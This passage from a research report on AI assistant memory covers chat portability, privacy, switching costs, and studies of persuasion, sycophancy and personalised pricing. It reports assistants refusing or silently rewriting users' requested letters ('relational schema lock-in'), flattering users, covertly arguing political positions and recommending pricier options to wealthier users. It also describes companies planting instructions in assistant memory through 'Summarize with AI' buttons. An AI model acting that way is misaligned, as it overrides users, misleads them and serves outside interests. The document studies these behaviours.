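Google also accepts transcripts. According to its help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, a user can upload a ZIP file of up to 5 GB from ChatGPT or Claude and continue her old chats in Gemini. Processing may take a day, and only adults with personal accounts can use the tool. Google at first left out the UK and the rest of Europe. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* reports that the UK launch began on April 29, 2026, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the wider European launch.

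Challengers have the most to gain from import tools. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, October 2026) lists Google and Meta as accepting chat files and Anthropic as accepting a memory summary, but mentions no import tool from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* describes how users of the university version of ChatGPT can upload an exported conversation to a new chat, where it serves as reference for that chat only.

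Pasted text also makes the user depend on the company she is leaving. She relies on her old assistant to produce a full and accurate list, which she can't check independently. Anthropic's prompt asks for the date of each entry but not whether she stated the fact or the system guessed it. If she asked ChatGPT for bands similar to Nirvana and it inferred that she likes Nirvana, the new assistant receives that guess in a message from her, so it looks like her own statement.

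An experiment on long documents gives some idea of how much a summary can lose. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, asked a model questions about 100 legal contracts. Replacing the passage that held the answer with a summary lowered the quality score by 0.211, almost as much as replacing it with irrelevant text (0.222). Compressing only the irrelevant parts made almost no difference. Contracts differ from personal histories, but memory summaries have the same problem, because nobody writing one knows which details the user will need later.

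Full transcripts avoid that problem, and the computing cost of reading them is a weak reason not to move them. Lu and colleagues found that a small model running on a laptop graphics card took 48 seconds to process about 65,000 tokens (word fragments) from scratch, at a cost of less than a tenth of a cent. When the text was already cached, the same request took a fifth of a second and cost 237 times less. Commercial models cost more to run, but a new provider can also cache a history once it has read it. A user who moves therefore loses the caching discount only until the new provider has read her history, and she would also lose it if her old provider's cache expired.

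### What European law requires

Under the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR, people can obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly to the second where technically feasible. The right covers data processed by automated means on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with them.

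Article 20 covers only data that a user has "provided" to a company. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities read that word to include data a company observes as someone uses a service, such as a search history, but to exclude what the company infers or derives from that data. A user's messages and uploads are therefore covered, and a memory entry that repeats her words probably is too. If the company infers from remarks in a dozen chats that she fears failure, that part of her profile probably isn't covered. She can ask to see it under the separate right of access, which the participants in Dash and colleagues' study used, but that right doesn't oblige the company to send it to a rival.

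The exclusion of inferences may matter less for assistants than for older services. A new provider that receives the full transcripts can use its own model to draw the inferences again, perhaps better. But this works only if the transcripts are transferred, and the Data Transfer Initiative reports that direct transfers between companies remain rare. It doubts that technical difficulty still justifies this. Some groups want the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest platforms.

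### Shared formats and memory held by the user

The Data Transfer Initiative began its work on AI with Pi's export. Its 2024 piece *An inflection point for personal AI portability* argued that a download is of limited use unless other services can read it. The organisation has since written a common format for conversation histories that covers messages, context and metadata, according to its *AI & Data Portability*. The organisation's principles go further than Article 20 as regulators read it, because they include any personal data that a provider uses to customise the service.

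Companies now store memory in incompatible ways, and *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes an open format for moving it between them. It isn't obvious that a shared format is necessary, since a language model can read almost any text. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* suggests that if importers can make sense of data in any form, much of the old problem of translating between formats disappears. That is probably true of the content, but less true of the labels recording who stated a fact, when, and how certain it is, because a model can't recover a label that nobody exported.

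A more radical option is to keep the memory outside the assistant. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division, describes such a design, called the Human Context Protocol. The user has one memory store, and each assistant must request information from it. A permission service checks what that assistant may see, a router selects the minimum the task needs, and a log records every access and change. In the report's example, a student moving to a new maths program lets it read only her maths results and learning preferences. The design also keeps facts the user has declared separate from a model's inferences, and the user can correct both.

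Changing assistants would then mean giving one company permission and withdrawing it from another, which would remove most of the difficulty of switching. But earlier personal data stores failed to spread partly because people had to run them themselves, and the report concedes that the companies best placed to build rich memories gain most from keeping them closed. The protocol also can't make an assistant forget what it has already read. If users relied on one company to host the store, that company could acquire the bargaining power that assistant companies had lost. In September 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* still called progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete". Personal data now sits in the tools, permissions and workspaces around a model as well as in its chats, which makes it harder to decide what an export should contain.

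### More copies in more places

Moving a record usually means copying it, so unless the user deletes the original, two companies hold what she has said about matters such as her health or job search, each under its own terms. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models, though she can delete them. A thief could also infer personal details from the exported file alone. Help Net Security's *AI Paper Trail shows the privacy cost of talking to AI* describes a free program from Proton, a privacy company, that reads such a file and reports what someone could infer from it.

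In 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, released a tool called Selective Memory to reduce this risk. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, it runs on the user's own device, reads an export from ChatGPT or Claude, and uses simple keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user chooses which conversations to keep and what to black out, and gets an edited file for her new assistant. Users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one. The Center presents the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act.

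Even with easier software, keyword rules would miss some sensitive information. The filtering experiments by Kaneko and colleagues showed that a model can infer personal attributes from messages that never state them. What counts as sensitive also depends on where someone lives. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that revealing ethnicity or protest activity can be dangerous in a conflict zone, where a readable chat archive on a phone could endanger its owner at a checkpoint.

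### Whether memory keeps people from leaving

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the costs of switching between AI assistants are negligible, since anyone can open another browser tab. They surveyed AI users in late 2025, mainly through technology forums and professional networks. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9% had used at least three.

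The answers to their price question also suggest that providers have little room for hold-up. They asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise, and only 43.5% said they would keep their plan. Another 21.7% would downgrade, 20.3% would move to a rival, and 14.5% would stop using AI tools. If people did as they said, those who kept their plans would bring in only about 54% of the original revenue (0.435 × 1.25), and the downgraders probably wouldn't make up the rest. But people often threaten to leave over a price and then stay, and it's hard to believe that one in seven would give up AI altogether.

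Subscribing to a second assistant may do little to make the first replaceable, because history builds up mostly with the one a person uses most. All ten people in the study by Pyo and colleagues had a primary assistant for frequent tasks and turned to others for checking or specialised work. Four of them sometimes stayed with an assistant to avoid starting over, even though the study recruited only people who already used several. Another participant said he switched as soon as a model scored higher on the tests he trusted, so memory matters more to some users than to others.

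A much better model can be worth a day of re-teaching, and importing text shortens that day. But this applies only when one assistant is clearly better for the user's purposes. In the survey, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek scored between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5 for satisfaction. When assistants are that close, even a small inconvenience in switching can decide whether a user stays. The survey predates OpenAI's 2026 memory system and didn't include memory among its nine listed reasons for choosing an assistant. Long-term memory was the second most requested improvement, which suggests that many users didn't yet have much of it to lose.

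People can also be slow to switch for reasons other than memory. *State of AI* (2026) analysed use of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. It found that no single model dominated, but price alone explained little about which models people used, and switching could become difficult "both technically and behaviorally". Developers often store the conversation history themselves, so habit and software built around one model can keep them using it even without a provider's memory of them. A study of whether memory keeps consumers loyal would have to separate its effect from those of habit and existing software.

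The "QuitGPT" campaign of early 2026, which urged people to give up ChatGPT, came closest to a natural test of whether memory keeps users from leaving. In March the Data Transfer Initiative observed that people were choosing assistants for their values and in reaction to news, while companies and online commenters guided them through moving their data. Briefly's *Ditching ChatGPT for Claude AI just got much easier* cited the top ranking of Claude's iPhone app as a sign of its growing popularity. Evidently, many people tried a rival despite what ChatGPT remembered about them. But an app ranking reflects downloads and doesn't measure how many people cancelled ChatGPT, kept both or returned within a month. Anthropic's import tool also appeared at about the same time, so the ranking could reflect the tool, the protest or both. And people who leave on principle will put up with more inconvenience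 than people deciding whether to accept a slightly higher price.

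## How stored history shapes an assistant's influence on beliefs and decisions

A user who stays with one assistant keeps taking advice from a system that stores her history, and that history can affect her beliefs and decisions in three ways. The assistant can tailor its arguments to her, agree with her more readily, or give its profile of her more weight than her current request. Tailored persuasion requires someone who wants to change her mind, most likely the provider or a business that pays it. The other two effects can arise unintentionally from how companies train models and instruct them to use memory.

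### Arguments tailored to the person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

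GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which a study of this size can't distinguish from chance. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) directly compared GPT-4 with and without the facts. The odds were 48.7% higher with them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the facts may have helped a great deal or not at all. The article originally said that personal data had made the difference, but that claim rested on a calculation error.

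A far larger set of experiments found a small gain from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest put the participant's initial rating of the issue, and a written explanation of it, into the model's prompt. They also trained models on earlier conversations paired with those answers and nine further facts about each participant, such as age and party. Finally, they used a separate model, trained on the same personal data, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

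On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to persuade. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the effect of personal data was about the same as that of one or two more claims.

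After the correction, the two results hardly conflict. The key comparison in the debate study had only 150 people on each side, far too few to detect a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The tasks also differed. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more. The models in the larger experiments had up to ten turns and could offer many arguments. They could also learn participants' views during the conversation, which makes advance knowledge less valuable.

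Neither team gave its models anything like a memory store. Dash and colleagues found that about half of the entries in such a store record goals, fears and other psychological information. This information may aid persuasion more than demographic facts do, at least in selling. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT to match marketing, political and health messages to people's personality or ideology. The matched messages had more influence, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. Most of the large experiments concern politics, and people may defend their political opinions more strongly than their product choices.

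### Covert persuasion by a familiar assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to everyday use. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant.

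The researchers then randomly chose one group and instructed the assistant to argue against each member's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. A control group used the assistant unchanged. A third group also used it unchanged until the end, when each member had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. If the survey had been a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about one, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

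One reason is that the assistant had few chances to raise the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's version of the assistant to create more openings. But the lack of openings doesn't explain the whole gap. The estimated effect on people who did receive the message was still only 0.068. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many of these conversations and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is also a weak argument. The sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

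The campaign also had a downside for whoever ran it. People in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using or recommend it, although they used it about as much during the study. A provider has reason to avoid that reaction, but less reason if its users would find it hard to leave.

Velez and colleagues didn't compare an assistant with and without memory, so their result doesn't show how much a user's history adds. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made that comparison. They had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The assistant had summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the rest.

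Memory did not make people feel closer to the assistant or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. People in the memory group did accept, on average, about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than those without personalisation, but this finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the many outcomes examined. Both personalised groups were at first less willing to follow the assistant's advice. The memory group's assistant had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off. The number of personal details people revealed also rose faster in the memory group, which fits the disclosure loop that Kaneko and colleagues found.

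### Memory and agreement

A stored history can also make an assistant more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect with real histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 queries each.

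The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that software had condensed from those conversations. The changes below are regression estimates in percentage points.

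| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, although the conversations contained more about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prompt caused the difference, since the profile came with an instruction to personalise. If they are right, the provider's instructions about memory can matter more than the memory's contents.

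Some of the increase did not depend on the user's own history, because agreement still rose by 5 to 15 points in three of the models when the researchers used unrelated, computer-generated conversations instead. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories and the researchers had to exclude those. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, did not become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of history, so memory does not necessarily have this effect.

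Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how closely each explanation reflected their views. History alone made no significant difference, but when the model could work out a student's politics, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing. GPT-4.1 Mini could describe the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately from their ordinary use. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) notes that nobody has directly tested how personalisation changes the news an assistant presents.

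### When memories surface in the wrong place

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on deliberately difficult cases, each pairing a question with a list of 4 to 16 invented memories. In the 200 sycophancy cases, the question calls for an objective answer and the memories include a belief or identity that could bias it. The median model failed 97.8% of these. Another 200 cases test whether a memory from one part of life surfaces in a conversation about another. The median model failed 53% of these, and memories about education intruded especially often on health questions.

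These rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in daily use. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also worked on models outside the search. They also counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. If each answer fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

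$$1-(1-p)^3$$

and a rate of 53% corresponds to a $p$ of about 22%. Some cases are harder than others, so the failure rate for a single answer lies somewhere between 22% and 53%. The same calculation for sycophancy gives at least 72%, so the counting rule can't account for most of those failures.

The models' general habits can't explain these failures either. When the researchers swapped memories between cases, failures from unrelated memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of their earlier level. Turning memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially. Failure rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 let unrelated memories intrude in 4% of cases and was sycophantic in 59%, while the rates for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B were 91% and 100%.

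Showing the model only memories that are close in meaning to the question reduces intrusions and sycophancy, but it also makes the model miss helpful memories. At the strictest setting tested, intrusions fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, while the models failed to use a helpful memory in 97% of the cases that called for one, up from 20%. An instruction to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as facts was a better compromise.

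Providers may lack a commercial reason to make such changes. CJR cites a study in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again. Sycophancy of this kind reinforces whatever a user already believes, rather than steering her towards something the provider has chosen. It can still make her value the assistant more, and in the price example users who value it more also pay more.

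Outsiders can try to steer a user by adding instructions to her assistant's memory. In February 2026, according to CJR, Microsoft researchers reported that 31 companies had tried to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies wanted assistants to remember them as trusted sources or recommend their products first. A user who later asked for a recommendation would have no obvious reason to suspect a button she had clicked weeks before.

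### When the assistant puts the past first

Wei Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* deals with the opposite of an assistant agreeing too readily. Yang calls an assistant's organised picture of a particular user a "relational schema". The schema connects remembered facts into expectations about what the user is like, what she has committed herself to and how the assistant should help her. In relational schema lock-in, the assistant lets this picture override her current instruction without her permission.

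Suppose a user has said for months that she would never leave her job, and then asks for a resignation letter. A sycophantic assistant tells her that resigning is a brilliant idea. An assistant with relational schema lock-in withholds the letter, or writes one that asks for unpaid leave. Yang distinguishes the two by time, with sycophancy giving too much weight to what the user says now and lock-in to who she has been. The sycophancy in PersistBench doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because the model deferred to beliefs that might be months old. The clearer test is whether the assistant went against an instruction.

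Yang first looked for the problem in public posts, and found 118 relevant reports on Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, listed that day's earlier requests, including a surfing scene and some pixel art, and told the user this was procrastination. Another assistant cited a remark about poor sleep when it turned down an unrelated technical request. An engineering student said that an assistant refused to help choose electrical parts for an aerospace project while the student was logged in, but helped when the student was signed out.

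These posts show that some users run into such behaviour, but not how common it is, because people choose what to post and Yang searched for complaints of this kind. Some of the posts describe companion apps pleading with users not to delete them, and the real cause there may be the company's interest in keeping customers.

### The 270 test runs

In a controlled test, Yang had six models each talk for ten rounds with software that played an executive. The executive had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. In one version of the conversation the executive stood by the decision, in another wavered but kept returning to it, and in a third came to regret it. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason, asking for an email offering Alex full reinstatement after the first two versions and an announcement ruling out Alex's return after the third. Yang ran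 each combination of model and version 15 times, for a total of 270 runs.

The models delivered the requested text in 197 runs. They refused outright in 24, and in 49 they withheld the text and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Yang also gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, and they complied with all 130. The sixth model, Gemini, was no longer available.

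In a second scenario, a founder spent ten turns talking through a plan to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked the model for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 runs. In 36 runs it wrote an email announcing a pause or delay instead, and in the other 45 it withheld the email or refused to write it.

| Model | Delivered text about Alex (of 45) | Delivered texts with unrequested changes | Board email: as asked / different decision / withheld (of 15) |
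|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The no-history check rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the models objected to the requests themselves. It doesn't quite prove that their picture of the user was responsible, because each model had helped build the case for the earlier decision and may partly have been sticking to its own argument. But the replies support Yang's explanation. In 46 of the 49 cases where a model held back the text and asked questions, it cited something specific to the executive, usually the executive's own words. Yang did not test what happens when the user gives a reason for the change.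 A conscientious human assistant might also question such an abrupt reversal.

A model can draw on a user's history without overriding her. After each request, the executive asked whether there was anything else worth hearing before acting. The models gave an opinion based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 delivered all 45 texts and then gave such an opinion every time.

The unrequested changes are harder to interpret. They appeared in 71 of the 197 delivered texts, and most softened the message by adding an apology or self-blame while keeping the decision. DeepSeek changed 28 of its 29 offers to Alex but only 1 of its 15 announcements, so it may add an apology to any letter that offers someone their job back. The no-history check counted only whether models delivered a text, so it doesn't show how many of these changes came from the conversation. The board emails are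 stronger evidence of silent override, because there the models changed the decision itself.

### What people do with an altered text

Yang then tested how people respond in an experiment with 360 US adults. Each played an investor with $10,000 in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant to write a letter urging others to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor pulled out. All 360 participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement giving a reason, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted six replies for the assistant and randomly assigned one to each participant.

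When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter without objecting, 88% of participants sent it. When it objected first, between 47% and 60% sent a letter, depending on how it objected, and every letter sent cancelled the investment. In another version, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling participants. 87% sent a letter, but only 12% sent one that cancelled the investment, while three quarters sent the suspension letter. Of those 45 people, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

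These participants rated their assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did participants whose assistant had done as they asked. An organisation that checked only whether its assistants finished their tasks would also have seen almost no difference, with completion rates of 87% and 88%.

Real users may read more carefully than participants in an invented scenario. Even when the assistant complied, 43% of participants ended up preferring suspension to the cancellation they had requested, so many of them were not firmly committed to cancelling. Participants could ask for changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves.

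In the experiment, an assistant that quoted the participant's earlier reasons reduced sending by about as much as one that reopened the decision without mentioning them, so the result doesn't show that memory makes an objection more persuasive. Memory matters in lock-in mainly because it gives the assistant a reason to intervene. Once the assistant has changed the text, the user's trust is enough for the change to take effect.

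### Keeping someone to a commitment

Sometimes people want an assistant to hold them to what they said before. One programmer in Yang's collection told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn how the software fitted together. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, a self-contained unit of code, the assistant declined because of the earlier instruction, and the programmer was delighted.

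Yang counts this as legitimate because the user had authorised it. The programmer made the rule, explained it and meant it to last. The assistant that refused the image prompt had no such rule and acted on its own theory that the user was procrastinating.

Authorisation doesn't settle every case, because the later request also came from the user. The assistant could not know whether the programmer was giving in to the temptation the rule existed to prevent, or had a deadline and no longer cared about learning. The programmer's delight came too late to justify the refusal, and a better justification is that the rule covered exactly this request and the programmer could have cancelled it in a sentence. If the assistant had kept refusing after the programmer said "forget the rule, I need this today", it would have been interfering. A general remark such as "I like working things out for myself"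 would also give the assistant much less authority than an explicit rule. To distinguish remarks from rules later, a memory store would have to record who set a rule and why, much as Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each entry with its source.

Asking the user has a drawback. When the assistant in one version of Yang's experiment asked whether participants wanted its view or preferred to go straight ahead, only 61% then sent a letter. Yang therefore recommends saving such questions for important decisions. Otherwise, the assistant should let the current instruction prevail if it is permissible, point out any material change outside the document, and get approval for it.

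However, the pause may have helped some of those who stopped avoid a letter they would have regretted, since 43% of the participants who got exactly what they had asked for came to prefer suspension. But even when the assistant is right, a silent substitution, unlike an open objection, prevents the user from deciding for herself whether she is making a mistake.

### Influence over years

Nobody has measured the influence an assistant builds up over years of advising someone through events such as a divorce or a change of job. Among these studies, the covert campaign lasted eight weeks and the students' histories covered two weeks. Yang's models worked within a single conversation, and the memories in PersistBench were invented.

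Studies of single conversations give some clues about how long an AI's influence lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on 2,782 people who rated their views again 5 to 10 months after a persuasive conversation with an AI or a human. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

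Whether such effects could add up depends on how they fade. Suppose an assistant has one persuasive conversation a month with a user, each shifts her opinion by $d$, and a share $r$ of any shift survives each month. The total then approaches

$$d + rd + r^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

With $r$ at 0.4, the total shift levels off at about $1.7d$, however many years the conversations continue. But at that rate almost nothing of a single shift would remain after ten months, whereas the follow-up found about a seventh of the original effect. If a seventh of every shift were permanent, two years of monthly conversations would leave a lasting change of $24d/7$, or about $3.4d$, and each further conversation would add to it.

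Real opinions may follow neither pattern, since a person could tire of the argument or reach a point where their opinion can't shift much further. Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in the effect across their weekly surveys, but their assistant's remarks were brief and rare. A proper test would randomly assign people to use an assistant with or without memory for a year or more and track their decisions. Providers are best placed to run this test because they control the memory and already have the users.

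## Personal knowledge in prices and negotiations

A record can also cost a user money without changing her mind, if it reveals the most she would pay, which economists call her willingness to pay. A seller also has a limit, the least it would accept. A bargainer who knows the other side's limit can push for nearly all of the difference between the two limits.

### What a seller gains by knowing

Suppose each buyer is equally likely to value a good at 20, 40 or 60, and supplying it costs nothing. A seller who can't tell buyers apart has to charge them all the same price. At 20 everyone buys, and the seller earns an average of 20 per buyer. At 60 only one in three buys, so the average is again 20. The seller does best at 40, where two in three buy and the average is 26.7. At that price, a buyer who values the good at 60 gains 20, and one who values it at 20 doesn't buy.

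A seller who knows each buyer's value charges exactly that value and earns 40 on average. Buyers get no surplus, though the one with the lowest value now gets the good. Half of the seller's extra 13.3 comes from charging the highest-value buyer more than before, and half comes from the new sale to the lowest-value buyer.

Most records reveal less than this, and the effect depends on what they reveal.

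| What the seller knows | Prices | Seller's average earnings | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 40 for all | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Who values the good at 20 | 20 for that buyer, 40 for the others | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Who values the good at 60 | 60 for that buyer, 40 for the others | 33.3 | 0 |
| Every buyer's value | 20, 40 and 60 | 40 | 0 |

Identifying the buyer willing to pay least works like a student discount, and nobody loses. But identifying the buyer willing to pay most takes away her gain. (The seller would earn just as much by charging the other two 20, and then the middle buyer would gain instead.) The effects in real markets also seem mixed. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Dubé and Misra that personalised prices raised sellers' profits substantially, with ambiguous effects on consumers.

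The example has only one seller. With competitors, a buyer who is asked for 60 can go elsewhere, provided she finds out what they charge. An assistant that compares prices for her could therefore protect her from personal pricing. But it may also have a record of her income, her need to fly to a funeral on Friday, and the extra she paid last time to avoid changing planes. How this information affects the price depends on whether the assistant acts in her interest, whether it accidentally reveals the most she would pay, and whether its provider earns money from sellers.

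### When the assistant works only for the user

An assistant can use a user's record against her wishes even if no seller has paid to influence it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models fixed lists of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. Their 32 invented users made the same requests but differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The models could look up these details before recommending five options.

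Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. For flights, the price gap between rich and poor users ranged from $13 with GPT-5-nano to $198 with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 also had a gap of $284 a month for insurance.

Wealthier people may want a better seat, so a price gap alone doesn't prove harm. A gap is harder to excuse when users ask for the cheapest flight. In those runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The gap was much smaller with GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). Stating a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

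Priyanshu and colleagues tested what models could infer from a user's email, though they did not test long-term memory. When models had the whole inbox but no profile, the flight gap was about a third as large as when they had direct access to the profile. Blocking financial details in the profile removed most of the gap, but blocking employment details raised Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap from $284 to $317. Hiding one sensitive category can therefore fail if the rest of the record still indicates the user's wealth.

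Information about what a user can afford can also make an assistant a worse negotiator. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real products such as cars and electronics. They told each model acting for a buyer to get the lowest possible price, and gave it one of five budgets. Buyers' models with large budgets compromised sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. A user who tells her assistant to spend up to $500 may therefore pay more than if she had said $300, even if the seller never learns either figure.

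### When sellers pay the provider

A provider that earns money from sellers has a reason to steer users towards them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this kind of steering in two shopping experiments with 2,012 people. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), an assistant that actively promoted randomly chosen eBooks got many more people to pick them than ordinary search placement did. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, a rough measure of how happy they were with it, and the promotion made no significant difference to their choice.

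Users have some defence, but only if they know they need it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A request of about thirty tokens from the user sharply reduced such recommendations in twelve models.

The large providers say their advertising works differently. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that ads do not influence answers and that OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate. The ads appear below responses on the Free and Go plans, and OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, among other signals. If a user leaves ad personalisation on, the system may also use what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls "select signals" from her broader use of ChatGPT. The settings include a switch for past chats and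 memory, and turning personalisation off limits the system to the current chat. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* quotes a promise in those settings that OpenAI never shares chats and memories with advertisers. So OpenAI uses what it knows about the user to choose ads and sells advertisers access to her attention, without giving them the chats and memories themselves.

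Not all ChatGPT ads have used memory. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes ads that depend on the current question, rough location and device, but not yet on memory. Free users can also refuse ads altogether in return for fewer messages a day.

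Meta gives users less choice. The company announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and ads (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2025). *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Fortune, 2025) reported that users could not opt out, although Meta would exclude some conversations automatically and would not at first apply the policy in the UK, the EU or South Korea. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Meta can therefore learn about users who never open the chatbot themselves.

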